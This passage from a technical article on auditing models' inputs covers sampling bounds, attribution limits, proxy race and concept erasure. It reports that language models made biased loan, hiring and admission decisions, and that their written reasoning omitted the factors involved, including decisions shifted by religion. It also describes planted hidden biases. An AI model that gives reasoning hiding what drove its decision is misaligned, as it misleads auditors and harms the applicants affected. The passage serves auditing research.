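| MinShap | no | no |
| Shuffling the group together | as part of the group | as part of the group |
| Leaving the group out and retraining | as part of the group, if it contains every copy | as part of the group, if it contains every copy |
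| Group knockoffs | as part of the group, if it contains every copy | as part of the group, if it contains every copy |

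## How much a finite audit can rule out

The comparison above assumes unlimited data, but a real auditor has a limited number of records and model runs. Some inputs will show no effect in any test, and the auditor then has to judge whether the model doesn't use them or the tests missed their effect.

### The sampling bound

Suppose that redrawing one input changes the output on a share p of records. One random test misses this with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all miss it with probability

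(1 − p)^n.

If an input changes the model's output in a fraction p of cases, an auditor needs about 3/p randomly chosen tests to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. For a p of one in ten thousand, that is about 30,000 tests. If none of them shows a change, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that p is below one in ten thousand. A lender with a million applicants a year could still have up to about 100 for whom the input matters, and no number of tests can show that p is zero.

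Testing each of 500 inputs 30,000 times takes 15 million runs. For 95% confidence in the whole list instead of in each entry, the auditor needs about 92,000 tests per input.

The choice of tests can matter more than their number. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 has an entry in a column for disability benefit, and the model refuses exactly those applicants. Redrawing the column at random changes the decision in about two records per 1,000, so the auditor needs about 1,500 tests for a 95% chance of seeing a change. If the auditor instead adds an entry to any approved applicant's record, the decision changes, so one test is enough.

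For the earlier model with three identical columns, p is zero for each column, so no number of these single-column tests will reveal them.

### Testing whether a model uses at most k inputs

A k-junta is a function that depends on at most k of its input variables. A junta test runs a black-box function on chosen inputs to distinguish k-juntas from functions that differ from every k-junta on at least a fraction ε of inputs.

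Suppose a lender claims that its model uses at most 20 of 500 inputs. Arora, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Sparse Functions over the Reals*, describe a test that works roughly like this:

1. Assign the inputs at random to buckets, using on the order of k² of them, so that k used inputs would probably land in different buckets.
2. Take a random record and redraw all the inputs except those in buckets already known to matter.
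3. If the output changes, use the halving search described earlier, on buckets instead of single inputs, to find one that matters.
4. Repeat. Reject the claim if more than k buckets turn out to matter, and otherwise accept it.

Each bucket on the list contains at least one input that the model uses, so 21 buckets prove that the lender's claim is false. The test therefore never rejects a true claim. *Distribution-free Junta Testing* (2018) reports that a test of this kind by Blais has at least a 2/3 chance of rejecting a claim that is wrong by at least ε. The chance that three independent runs all miss such a claim is at most 1/27.

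Blais's test needs on the order of k/ε + k·log k queries. For 20 inputs and an ε of 1%, that is roughly 2,000 times some constant, whether the table has 500 columns or 50,000. If the auditor must fix all the queries in advance, the main term rises to about k^(3/2)/ε, or 9,000, as Chen, Servedio and colleagues (2017) proved in *Settling the query complexity of non-adaptive junta testing*. *Classes Testable with O(1/ε) Queries for ε Below an n-Independent Threshold* (Bshouty and Haddad, 2026) shows that for a fixed k and a small enough ε, a number of queries proportional to 1/ε is sufficient. It is also necessary, so reducing ε increases the number of queries by about the same factor as in the sampling bound.

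A finite audit can give only an approximate guarantee. A model might depend on just 20 inputs except at one combination of values, where a 21st decides the outcome. With 500 yes-or-no inputs there are 2^500 combinations, and the auditor would have to test the right one to detect the 21st input. If the lender's software rounds its scores, the audit can also miss an input whose effect disappears in the rounding, as Arora and colleagues note for linear functions.

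The standard test also measures ε over artificial records in which all the inputs vary independently. This exposes copies, but the 1% of records that the guarantee leaves out could include every real applicant. *Distribution-free Junta Testing* instead measures ε over an unknown distribution, which could be the lender's applicants. The guarantee then doesn't cover exact copies. For example, model C uses two inputs but matches model A on every real record, so the test may accept the claim that model C uses only one.

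A lender might object to failing the test because of a 21st input with a trivial effect. A test that tolerates such small departures needs many more queries. For the test in *Junta correlation is testable* (2019), the number of queries grows exponentially with k.

### What importance scores cannot answer

Importance scores can't always replace these queries. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some questions, common scores are no better than guessing. The theorems cover every method with two properties.

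- The method is complete, meaning that the credits add up to the difference between the record's output and the average output over a set of baseline records.
- It is linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's credit depends only on its own function.

Shapley values have both properties. So do Integrated Gradients, which add up the model's slope along a straight line from a baseline to the record.

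The question is what happens to the output if one feature of a particular record changes by a small amount. An auditor might ask whether the output responds at all, and an applicant might ask whether to raise or lower the feature. Suppose the auditor uses the credit to decide between "responds" and "does not respond". Let sensitivity be the probability of a correct answer for the least favourable model that responds, and specificity the same for models that don't. The theorem says that

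specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1,

and a coin toss already reaches 1.

For example, suppose a model's only input is a score. The applicant has a score of 5, and the baseline is two people with scores of 1 and 9. The credit is the model's output for the applicant minus its average output for the two baseline people.

| Model | Output at 1 | At 4 | At 5 | At 6 | At 9 | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
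| Flat everywhere | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rising | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Flat near the applicant | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Falling near the applicant | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A model can have a credit of zero whether it ignores small changes or responds to them. A model can also have a positive credit even though raising the score lowers the output. The proof shows more generally that, for any behaviour near the record, changing the model elsewhere can give the credit any chosen value. This requires a class of models flexible enough to allow such changes, which includes neural networks of reasonable size but not linear models.

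A nonzero interventional Shapley value proves that the model uses the input somewhere, but a value of zero for one applicant doesn't prove that the model ignores the input, even near that applicant.

The theorem describes the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tables and three image collections. For 20 records per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and compared the model's actual behaviour with the behaviour they inferred from the scores. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. On the tables, simpler methods, such as measuring the model's slope at the record, sometimes did much better. On images, no method clearly beat guessing. The experiments did not include tree-based models, which many lenders use.

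Their remedy is to define the question precisely and then run the model on many altered records. Suppose the output can never change by more than L times the change in a feature. An effect that reaches ε at one point can't then be confined to that point, because the output needs room to rise and fall. With n random values within a distance δ of the record, the test detects such an effect with probability

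1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n,

which is the sampling bound with p = 2ε/(Lδ). In their example with ten features, about 20,000 runs detect a 1% change in the output with a probability of over 90%. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features changed together. The guarantee also doesn't apply to decision trees, whose output jumps at each split, so that no finite L exists.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports another impossibility result, which holds even for very simple functions if they contain one group of correlated features. The paper proposes giving credit to groups instead of single features, which also worked best for copies in the previous section.

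### False alarms and small groups

Tests for associations in data can produce false alarms, whereas changing a deterministic model's inputs does not. At the usual 5% level, testing 1,000 useless columns flags about 50 of them, and testing all 499,500 pairs flags about 25,000. The standard correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a given effect, the auditor then needs about three times as many records for the single columns, and five times as many for the pairs, as without the correction. Many lenders can meet that requirement, but a complete search for weak relevance would have to cover every subset of columns.

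An audit is more likely to miss a disparity when the affected group is small. Suppose a lender approves 60% of other applicants but only 50% of a protected group, and the auditor has 2,000 records. If half the records are from that group, a standard test detects the gap more than 99% of the time. If only 3% are, or 60 people, the test detects it only about a third of the time. The auditor can miss a column that is a proxy for this group for the same reason.

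Groups become even smaller when attributes are combined. With ten yes-or-no attributes, an auditor can define 59,048 subgroups by fixing the values of one or more attributes. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) shows that a large enough sample can support an audit of very many subgroups if their structure is simple enough. But finding the disadvantaged subgroups is as hard as a learning problem. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) describes that problem as intractable, as far as anyone knows, for all but the simplest families of subgroups.

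Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use resampling to calculate margins of error that hold for all subgroups at once, even if there are infinitely many. This controls false alarms without testing each subgroup separately. The method can't supply missing records, though, and estimates for very small subgroups remain uncertain, as *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) points out.

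### Guessed group membership

Many auditors don't know who belongs to which group. US law generally bars lenders from recording race for loans other than mortgages, so lenders and regulators often guess it from surnames and addresses. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give its formula for the probability that a person with surname s in area g belongs to group r:

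P(r | s, g) = P(r | s)·P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s)·P(g | r′),

where the sum runs over all the groups. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname belong to the group, and 0.3% of the group live in the applicant's area, compared with 0.1% of everyone else. The probability is then 0.0018 / (0.0018 + 0.0004), or 82%. The formula assumes that surname and address are independent within each group, which is false if relatives live near each other.

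Sharma works out how guessing weakens a proxy signal. Suppose the group makes up half of all applicants, and the guesses are 0.9 for every member and 0.1 for everyone else. In one range of a feature's values, 95% of the people are members. The average guess there is

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86.

With a threshold of 0.95, the test misses the proxy. The evidence for membership looks like about 6 to 1 when it is really 19 to 1.

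The auditor can correct for this by lowering the threshold to 0.86. That requires measuring the average guess for each group in a sample of people whose membership is known. People who volunteer this information may not be typical. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) found measurable differences between people who volunteered it and people who didn't. It also warns that BISG gives nearly equal probabilities for every group when neither surname nor address is distinctive.

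Sharma adds that the correction fails if the feature under test was also used to make the guess. This applies to the lender, because x1 describes the applicant's neighbourhood. Suppose the guesses average out to the true share of members within each neighbourhood. A neighbourhood with 95% members is then measured at 95%, undiluted, so the lowered threshold wrongly flags a neighbourhood with 86%.

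Guessing who belongs to a group also distorts the measured gap between groups. Suppose an insurer charges members $120 on average and everyone else $100. If 80% of the people labelled as members are members, and so are 5% of the people labelled as non-members, the labelled groups pay an average of $116 and $101, so the measured gap is $15 instead of $20. But Xin, Hooker and Huang found in North Carolina insurance data that guessing can exaggerate a gap, because the errors varied with an area's racial make-up and income, and with the part of the price that their other variables didn't explain.

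A correction in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) assumes that surnames don't help predict the outcome once race, address and the other recorded attributes are known. Xin, Hooker and Huang report from earlier work that, without some such assumption, the data may only narrow the racial disparity to a range.

### What each kind of access allows

More access helps with some of these limits but not others.

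| Access | What an auditor can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model on chosen records | that the model uses an input, and a limit on how often any other input matters | whether an input never matters, and which columns a later model could use |
| Training data | which columns carry the same information, and how well each reveals a group if membership is known | which of those columns the deployed model uses |
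| The model's weights or code | for some models, that an input never matters | which columns a later model could use |

An auditor who reads a model's weights or code can sometimes prove that it ignores a column, which no amount of sampling can do. If a column appears in none of a tree's splits, or has a weight of zero in a linear model, the model doesn't use it. An auditor can therefore list every column that the code reads and be certain that no other column matters. The list may include columns that don't affect the output, because a tree can split on a column and give the same answer on both sides. Removing these columns with certainty can require the proofs described earlier, which are hard for forests and neural networks. Training rarely sets all of a network's weights for an input to exactly zero, so a network's list usually contains every input.

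Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should at least be able to run the model, which gives direct evidence about the system without exposing the company's code or data. They accept that such tests can't reveal a developer's intentions and that some audits need more access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue for more access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Their argument is stronger when the goal is a complete list of inputs, because auditors need the weights or code to prove that an input never matters. Developers can also build models that mislead explanation tools.

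Cen and Alur also compare an audit to a statistical test in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption. If the law presumes that a lender ignores an input, a single output that changes when only that input changes disproves it. If the law presumes that the lender uses the input, the lender can never prove otherwise by running the model, but 30,000 tests with no change in output can show that the input probably matters for fewer than one record in ten thousand. A regulator who wants to rely on such tests has to decide how small that fraction must be.

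## Whether a list of inputs makes sense for images and text

Every input discussed so far has been a column with a name. A network that reads x-rays receives pixels instead, 102,400 of them for a 320-by-320 image. It usually uses all of them, so the complete list of used inputs is easy to produce, but the list is the same whether or not the network relies on race. Language models pose the same problem, since their inputs are the words at each position in a text.

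A column in the lender's table means the same thing in every record, but the pixel in row 40 and column 60 might show a rib in one image and a hospital's label in the next. An auditor needs to know about concepts, which are properties a person can name, such as a patient's build or a writer's dialect. A concept usually depends on many pixels or words together. Concepts also overlap, since a first name can indicate sex, ethnicity, religion and age at once. A table with 500 columns has 500 entries to check, but nobody can list every property of a photograph or a letter.

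The basic test still applies. A model depends on a concept if changing the concept, and nothing else, changes the output. The hard parts are making such a change and knowing which concepts to try.

### Race in medical images

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that neural networks can predict patients' self-reported race from medical images alone. Radiologists generally believe that they can't tell a patient's race from an x-ray. The study used nine collections of chest, hand and neck x-rays, chest CT scans and mammograms.

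The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random member of a group than to a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect network has an AUC of 1. The networks reached 0.91 to 0.99 on x-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. The chest x-ray networks also did well on images from hospitals that supplied none of their training data.

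To find the cue, the researchers first tried to predict race from the obvious candidates without the image, then hid or damaged parts of the image.

| Information available | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Age and breast density | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| Chest x-ray | above 0.95 |
| Chest x-ray without bone density information | about 0.95 |
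| Chest x-ray with added noise | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Blurred chest x-ray | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| Chest x-ray with the most influential regions covered | at least 0.67 |

The networks predicted race better than chance even from images reduced to 4 by 4 pixels. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, describes images filtered to keep only fine texture. The networks still predicted race from these images when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that they were x-rays.

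An experiment in that version also shows how redundant the information is. The researchers divided each chest x-ray into nine squares. When they blanked out any one square and retrained, the AUC for telling white patients from others stayed at 0.90 or 0.91. When they trained on one square alone, the AUC was 0.87 or 0.88 for the top row, 0.81 or 0.82 for the middle row, and 0.60 to 0.75 for the bottom row. Leaving out one input and retraining, which misses duplicated inputs in a table, would therefore have found no dependence on any of the nine squares. Gichoya and colleagues could not identify a feature of the images that explained the networks' accuracy.

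These results establish proxy capacity but not proxy use. Banerjee and colleagues came closer to testing use with a network trained to detect disease. They froze it, replaced its last layer, and trained the new layer to predict race. It reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients, so the network's internal features contained racial information. The researchers concluded that such networks are likely to use this information in their decisions, but the experiment didn't test that. A direct test would change the racial information in an image and check whether the diagnosis changed, which is difficult when nobody knows where the information is. Gichoya and colleagues cite evidence that chest x-ray models wrongly classify Black and female patients as healthy more often than white and male patients. This disparity is a reason for concern, but it could have causes other than proxy use.

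Networks recognise race better in some kinds of image than in others. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes networks that predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart. Their predictions of race were weaker and didn't transfer well between hospitals. The race predictions seemed to depend on known differences between the patient groups, which an auditor could measure.

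### Cues that the auditor does not suspect

If an auditor can't list the candidate concepts, an explanation of the network might suggest some. A common kind of explanation is a heat map of the pixels that most influenced a prediction. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by adding cues to training images. In one case they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand x-rays of children who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to estimate age. They counted a network as relying on the tag if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of the predictions to the pre-puberty class. Their other cues were stripes and a blurred background.

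The heat maps were compared with a map that highlighted only the tag, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Maps from the network that relied on the tag scored 0.65 to 0.81, but maps from a network that ignored it still scored 0.46 to 0.61 on the same images. An auditor who saw the tag highlighted could therefore wrongly conclude that a network relied on it. None of the heat-map methods reliably revealed the blur.

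An auditor who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without it. On those images, three of the four methods produced maps that were only weakly similar between the two networks (0.35 to 0.39), so the training had left some trace. But an auditor normally has no clean version of the network to compare with.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The median ratings for a classifier that relied on a planted cue were as follows.

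| Explanation shown | Participants unaware of possible cues | Participants warned about possible cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made unaware participants somewhat more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. Only the warned participants who had concept scores rejected it. These scores measure how a prediction responds to concepts the user has defined, so they can't reveal a concept the user hasn't thought of. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be able to detect unknown cues after all, and proposes a way to compare types of explanation on this task.

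### Several shortcuts at once

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, studied what happens when a dataset has several shortcuts. They made images of a car in front of a city or country background, with another object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task was to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training images, the background and the object each matched the type of car 95% of the time.

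A network with standard training was right 97.6% of the time on similar images. Its accuracy fell by 15 points when only the background was misleading, by 11 when only the object was, and by 69 when both were. As with the three identical columns, changing one cue at a time revealed only a small part of the dependence.

Li and colleagues next tried methods that use labels for a shortcut to correct for it. One method resampled the training images according to their background. After that, a misleading background no longer reduced accuracy, but the drop caused by a misleading object grew from 11 points to 36. When the method used labels for the object instead, the drop caused by a misleading background grew from 15 points to 60. Using labels for both cues kept every drop below 7 points, but accuracy on ordinary images fell to 71%.

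They also discovered a shortcut in ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs. Many of its training images of cartons have a Chinese watermark. When they added a similar watermark to the test images, a standard network's accuracy fell from 76% to 49%. An auditor listing likely cues would probably not have thought of the watermark. *MiMu* (2025) compares backgrounds and watermarks and finds that models rely more on backgrounds, but less so when the training images contain both cues. Copies of a column share importance in a similar way.

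*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) offers an explanation of why fixing one shortcut can make another look worse. In a simplified linear model, each cue adds its strength to a total if it points to the right answer and subtracts it if it misleads. The model is right if the total is above zero. Suppose the car has a strength of 1.5, and the background and the object each have a strength of 2.

| Misleading cues | Standard model | Model trained to ignore the background |
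|---|---|---|
| Object | 1.5 + 2 − 2 = 1.5, right | 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, wrong |
| Background and object | 1.5 − 2 − 2 = −2.5, wrong | 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, wrong |

The object's strength is the same in both models. The first row gets worse only because the background had been compensating for the misleading object. So if fixing one cue increases the loss from the other, that does not prove that the model relies more heavily on the remaining cue. The worst case, with both cues misleading, improves from −2.5 to −0.5, but the answer is still wrong.

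Alavi also tested networks that distinguished cats from dogs in images containing eight artificial shortcuts. Changing one shortcut rarely changed the predicted animal, because the other seven outweighed it. A test that counted changed predictions found none of the shortcuts in three of five runs, while one that measured changes in the network's score found all eight. An auditor who can see a model's scores should therefore compare them as well as its decisions. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Alavi used AI tools to help draft the proofs and run the experiments, so the results need independent confirmation.

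### Changing one property of a text

Text is easier to edit than x-rays. In counterfactual editing, an auditor changes one property of a job or loan application, keeps the rest the same, and compares the model's decisions on the two versions. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven language models this way, asking them to act as recruiters, loan officers and admissions officers. In one test, the researchers added a sentence about religion to loan applications without changing the financial details. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than those from the majority religion.

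To judge whether such a gap is due to chance, they count only the pairs with different decisions. If b applications succeed only in the first version and c only in the second, the usual statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c).

With 65 and 35, the test statistic is 30²/100 = 9, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. But if the auditor tests 50 properties, the standard correction raises the threshold to about 10.8, and the same result is no longer significant.

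The table shows the gaps they found, in percentage points. It includes only effects that the models seldom cited in their written reasoning.

| Decision | Applications | In favour of women | In favour of minority applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job interview | 1,336 | 2.8 to 5.1, in five models | 2.7 to 5.1, in five models |
| Loan | 2,500 | 1.5 to 2.8, in five models | 2.0 to 6.0, in two models |
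| University admission | 1,500 | 2.6 to 6.0, in three models | 2.6 to 5.8, in four models |

No gap favoured men or the majority group. All seven models date from 2025, so newer models may behave differently. About a third of the effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, so the evidence for those is weak. Earlier work by Karvonen and Marks on the same CVs found larger gaps, of 6 to 12 points, which shrank when models wrote out their reasoning.

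For loans, three models favoured applicants with better English by 2.1 to 4.8 points, and two favoured a formal tone by 3.3 and 4.4 points. An audit that edited only names and pronouns would have missed both effects, even though fluency in English can be a proxy for ethnicity or national origin.

An edit can change more than the auditor intends. Making an application's English less fluent may also make it less clear, and adding a sentence about religion makes it longer. QwQ-32B favoured job applicants who spoke better Spanish, although the job description didn't mention languages. A follow-up test suggested that the model was responding partly to ethnicity or culture, not only to knowing another language. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model check the edits for such side effects, and it rejected 42% of the candidate properties. The check makes the remaining results more credible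 but leaves the rejected properties untested.

A placebo edit, such as replacing one man's name with another's, can help here. In Alavi's image experiments, a method gave false alarms for 10 of 30 placebo edits when it compared each edit with trivial pixel changes. It gave none when it compared each edit with another of the same kind, such as one background with another of the same type.

An edit can also change too little. Suppose a CV has a woman's name and lists a women's football club. If the auditor changes only the name and pronouns, the club still indicates that the applicant is a woman, just as x2 still carries the neighbourhood score after someone changes x1. The test measures the effect of the name and pronouns, so it may underestimate how much the model depends on gender. If the auditor also changes the club, the edit changes more of the signs of gender, but the model may be responding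 to the club for reasons other than gender.

### Factors missing from the written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can omit factors that influenced the answer, so an auditor cannot rely on it for a complete list. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a hint in the prompt can sway a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that models trained to reason at length also often used hints without mentioning them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes another sign of unfaithful reasoning, in which a model gives the same answer to two questions that logically require opposite answers and justifies it differently each time. It finds that reasoning models are generally more faithful, but not entirely so. A review of earlier work in *Lie to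 Me* (2026) adds that a model's reasoning can look faithful and still omit key factors.

In one pair of loan applications that differed only in religion, Claude Sonnet 4 called the same debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem in one version and said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it in the other. It did not mention religion in either case. Across all the pairs in which religion changed its decision, it cited religion in only 12.4%.

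Models differ greatly in how much they disclose. GPT-4.1 mentioned one race-related property in 6% of its ordinary responses, while Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned it in 67.5%. But Grok sometimes mentioned an applicant's background only to call it irrelevant to the loan. Arcuschin and colleagues count this as disclosure, although the background could still have affected the decision. They also compared QwQ-32B, which is trained to reason, with a related model that is not, and found the same number of undisclosed effects in both.

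### Searching for factors automatically

In most studies of this kind, researchers choose in advance which properties to edit. Arcuschin and colleagues automated that choice as well.

1. Sort the applications into ten groups by content, and show three from each group to a language model. Without seeing any decisions, it proposes properties that might matter and ways to add or remove each one.
2. Discard properties whose edits also change something else.
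3. Discard properties that the tested model already cites in more than 30% of its ordinary decisions.
4. Edit a growing sample of applications and compare the decisions, correcting for the number of properties tested. Stop early if the evidence is already strong or a clear result has become unlikely.
5. Report each property with a significant effect, unless the model cites it in more than 30% of the pairs with different decisions.

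The search found the effects of Spanish, English proficiency and formal tone without anyone suggesting them. The researchers also planted 40 biases by instructing a model to favour or disfavour certain applicants and hide it, and the search detected 34 of them. It missed the other six because the software that checks the written reasoning wrongly counted related financial terms as a mention of the bias. The 85% success rate therefore mainly reflects how well the method tests a property, and gives little indication of how many real factors it never proposes.

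Repeating the search can catch factors that a single run misses. In five runs on the same loan task and model, it found an effect of gender every time and an effect of English proficiency four times. But repetition can't reveal a factor that the language model never proposes. The proposals come from only 30 applications, and if those were a random sample, a property present in 1% of applications would have a 26% chance of appearing in at least one of them. The language model might still propose a property that doesn't appear, but nobody can calculate how likely that is.

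The search also discards factors cited openly in the model's output, some of them before testing their effect. That suits a study of undisclosed factors, but an auditor who wants every factor would have to remove those filters. Because the search tests one property at a time, it can miss combinations. If a model favoured the men from the two-schools example, changing only the school or only the year in the same proportion of applications from each group could help as many applications as it hurt, and the test would find no difference.

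To find candidate cues, Alavi's method for images compares images that a network gets wrong or is unsure about with those it gets right most confidently, and asks language models to suggest what distinguishes them. On standard test collections, it identified several known shortcuts, including backgrounds and a watermark. Testing the suggestions was harder, because when the method generated its own edits, only 14% to 43% of the edits it accepted changed the background from one type to the other. A suspected cue can therefore seem not to matter because the edit failed to change it.

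If an edit changes none of 2,500 randomly chosen decisions, the sampling bound from the previous section gives 95% confidence that it would change fewer than about 0.12% of similar decisions. Alavi gives a related guarantee that limits a network's error rate on edited images and allows for mistakes in checking the edits. That guarantee covers only the kinds of edit tried, one at a time, and doesn't limit the effect of a shortcut nobody has proposed. An auditor can therefore report which tested properties changed the decisions and how rarely the others could change them, but not what share of the model's factors the search has found.

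## Whether looking inside a network completes the list

Counterfactual edits can only test properties that a person or a language model has proposed. An auditor who has a network's weights can also look inside it. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. Any information from the input that affects the output must pass through these activations. If the auditor knew what they all represented, they would have a catalogue of the concepts available to the network.

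### Encoded and used information

A probe is a small model trained to predict a property from a network's activations. For example, an auditor could run a language model on letters by men and women, record the activations at one layer, and train a linear classifier to predict the writer's sex from them. Banerjee and colleagues used a probe to test for racial information in a disease-detecting network.

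If the probe succeeds, the activations encode the property, but the network may not use it. Suppose a layer has two activations, one for an applicant's income and one for sex, and the next layer multiplies the second by zero. A probe can read the applicant's sex perfectly, although that activation never affects the output. This is the same difference as the one between proxy capacity and proxy use. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues cite earlier findings that probes can beat chance even on meaningless labels, and that networks encode properties their task doesn't require.

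Researchers test whether a network uses a concept by erasing it from the activations, running the remaining layers, and checking whether the output changes. Unlike a text edit, erasure can remove many redundant traces of the concept at once. The result depends on how completely the method removes the concept and how much else it removes.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in *Null It Out*. For a property with two values, it works as follows.

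1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations h. The probe's weights form a vector w.
2. Remove the part of h that lies in the direction of w:

   h′ = h − w·(w·h) / (w·w).

The product w·h′ is now zero for every record, so this probe gives the same output for all of them.
3. Train a new probe on the altered activations and remove its direction too.
4. Repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common value.

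They tried it on word vectors, which represent the meanings of words as lists of numbers. At first, a linear classifier could separate male-associated from female-associated words perfectly. Its accuracy fell to 54.4% after ten rounds and 49.3% after 35. Removing ten directions chosen by hand, such as the difference between "woman" and "man", reduced it only to 80.7%. The vectors therefore held a lot of gender information in directions that people had not thought to list.

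Another test of INLP used almost 400,000 online biographies, each labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. Classifiers trained to predict the profession were better at recognising women in professions with many women. For a classifier based on word vectors, the correlation between this advantage and the share of women was 0.896, and INLP reduced it to 0.425. An earlier study that deleted names and pronouns from the text still found a correlation of 0.71, so those words accounted for only part of it.

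The number of rounds INLP needs depends on the probe as well as on the number of redundant copies. Suppose a layer has activations h1 = z + e and h2 = e, where z is group membership and e is unrelated noise. The best probe computes h1 − h2, which equals z. Removing its direction replaces both activations with their average, z/2 + e, which still contains some information about the group. INLP then needs a second round, even though h2 alone contained no information about the group.

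Now suppose h1 and h2 are exact copies, like the lender's two columns. Removing both takes one round if the probe gives them equal weight, but two if it uses only h1, because h2 remains after the first round.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that a single projection worked about as well against linear classifiers as 35 rounds of INLP. The projection removes the direction in which the two groups' average activations differ. In the example with noise, that direction is h1, and the remaining activation is unrelated to the group.

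### Closed-form erasure and its limits

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly when erasure succeeds against linear classifiers. No linear classifier can use the activations to predict the group better than a constant guess, under any convex measure of error, if and only if every group has the same average activations:

E[h | z] = E[h].

This is equivalent to every activation having zero covariance with group membership. Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), meets this condition with the smallest possible average change to the activations. It needs no repeated training, because a formula gives the answer directly:

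r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − E[h]).

Here W rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, P picks out the part that varies with the group, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. In the example with noise, LEACE turns h1 into e, up to a constant, and leaves h2 unchanged. It removes only z, whereas INLP's two rounds also remove e. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that for an attribute with two values, LEACE never removes more than one direction from the rescaled activations.

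Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to the biographies, using activations from BERT, a language model that predicts missing words. The profession classifier's accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the typical gap between its success rates for men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained the classifier on the altered activations, the gap rose to 0.158.

A likely reason is that LEACE's guarantee covers the whole dataset and not each profession separately. Suppose that three quarters of the women are nurses and the rest surgeons, while for men it is the reverse. One activation has these values:

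| | Nurses | Surgeons | Average over both professions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Men | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |

The average activation is the same for women and men, so LEACE changes nothing. But within either profession, a person's gender can still be read from the activation. Ravfogel and colleagues noticed this problem and trained each INLP probe on a single, randomly chosen profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also distinguishes erasing a concept across all the records from erasing it within each class of the task.

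Nonlinear readers can recover more than linear ones. In the two-schools example, men and women have the same average for the building and for the period, so LEACE leaves both columns unchanged. A nonlinear reader that combines them can still tell everyone's sex. After 35 rounds of INLP on the word vectors, a small neural network recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, while another type of nonlinear classifier did no better than chance. An auditor who tried only the second would have thought the gender information was gone.

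This matters because the later layers of a network are nonlinear too. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can block every nonlinear reader without damaging other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. Several methods try to approximate this goal. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, keep only the directions in which the activations for men and women have nearly the same distribution. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train one network to produce a version of the activations that is independent of gender, and another to rebuild the original activations from that version and the person's gender.

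The table shows their results on the biographies with BERT. Always guessing the more common gender gives an accuracy of 53.5%.

| Erasure | Accuracy of predicting gender | Accuracy of predicting profession |
|---|---|---|
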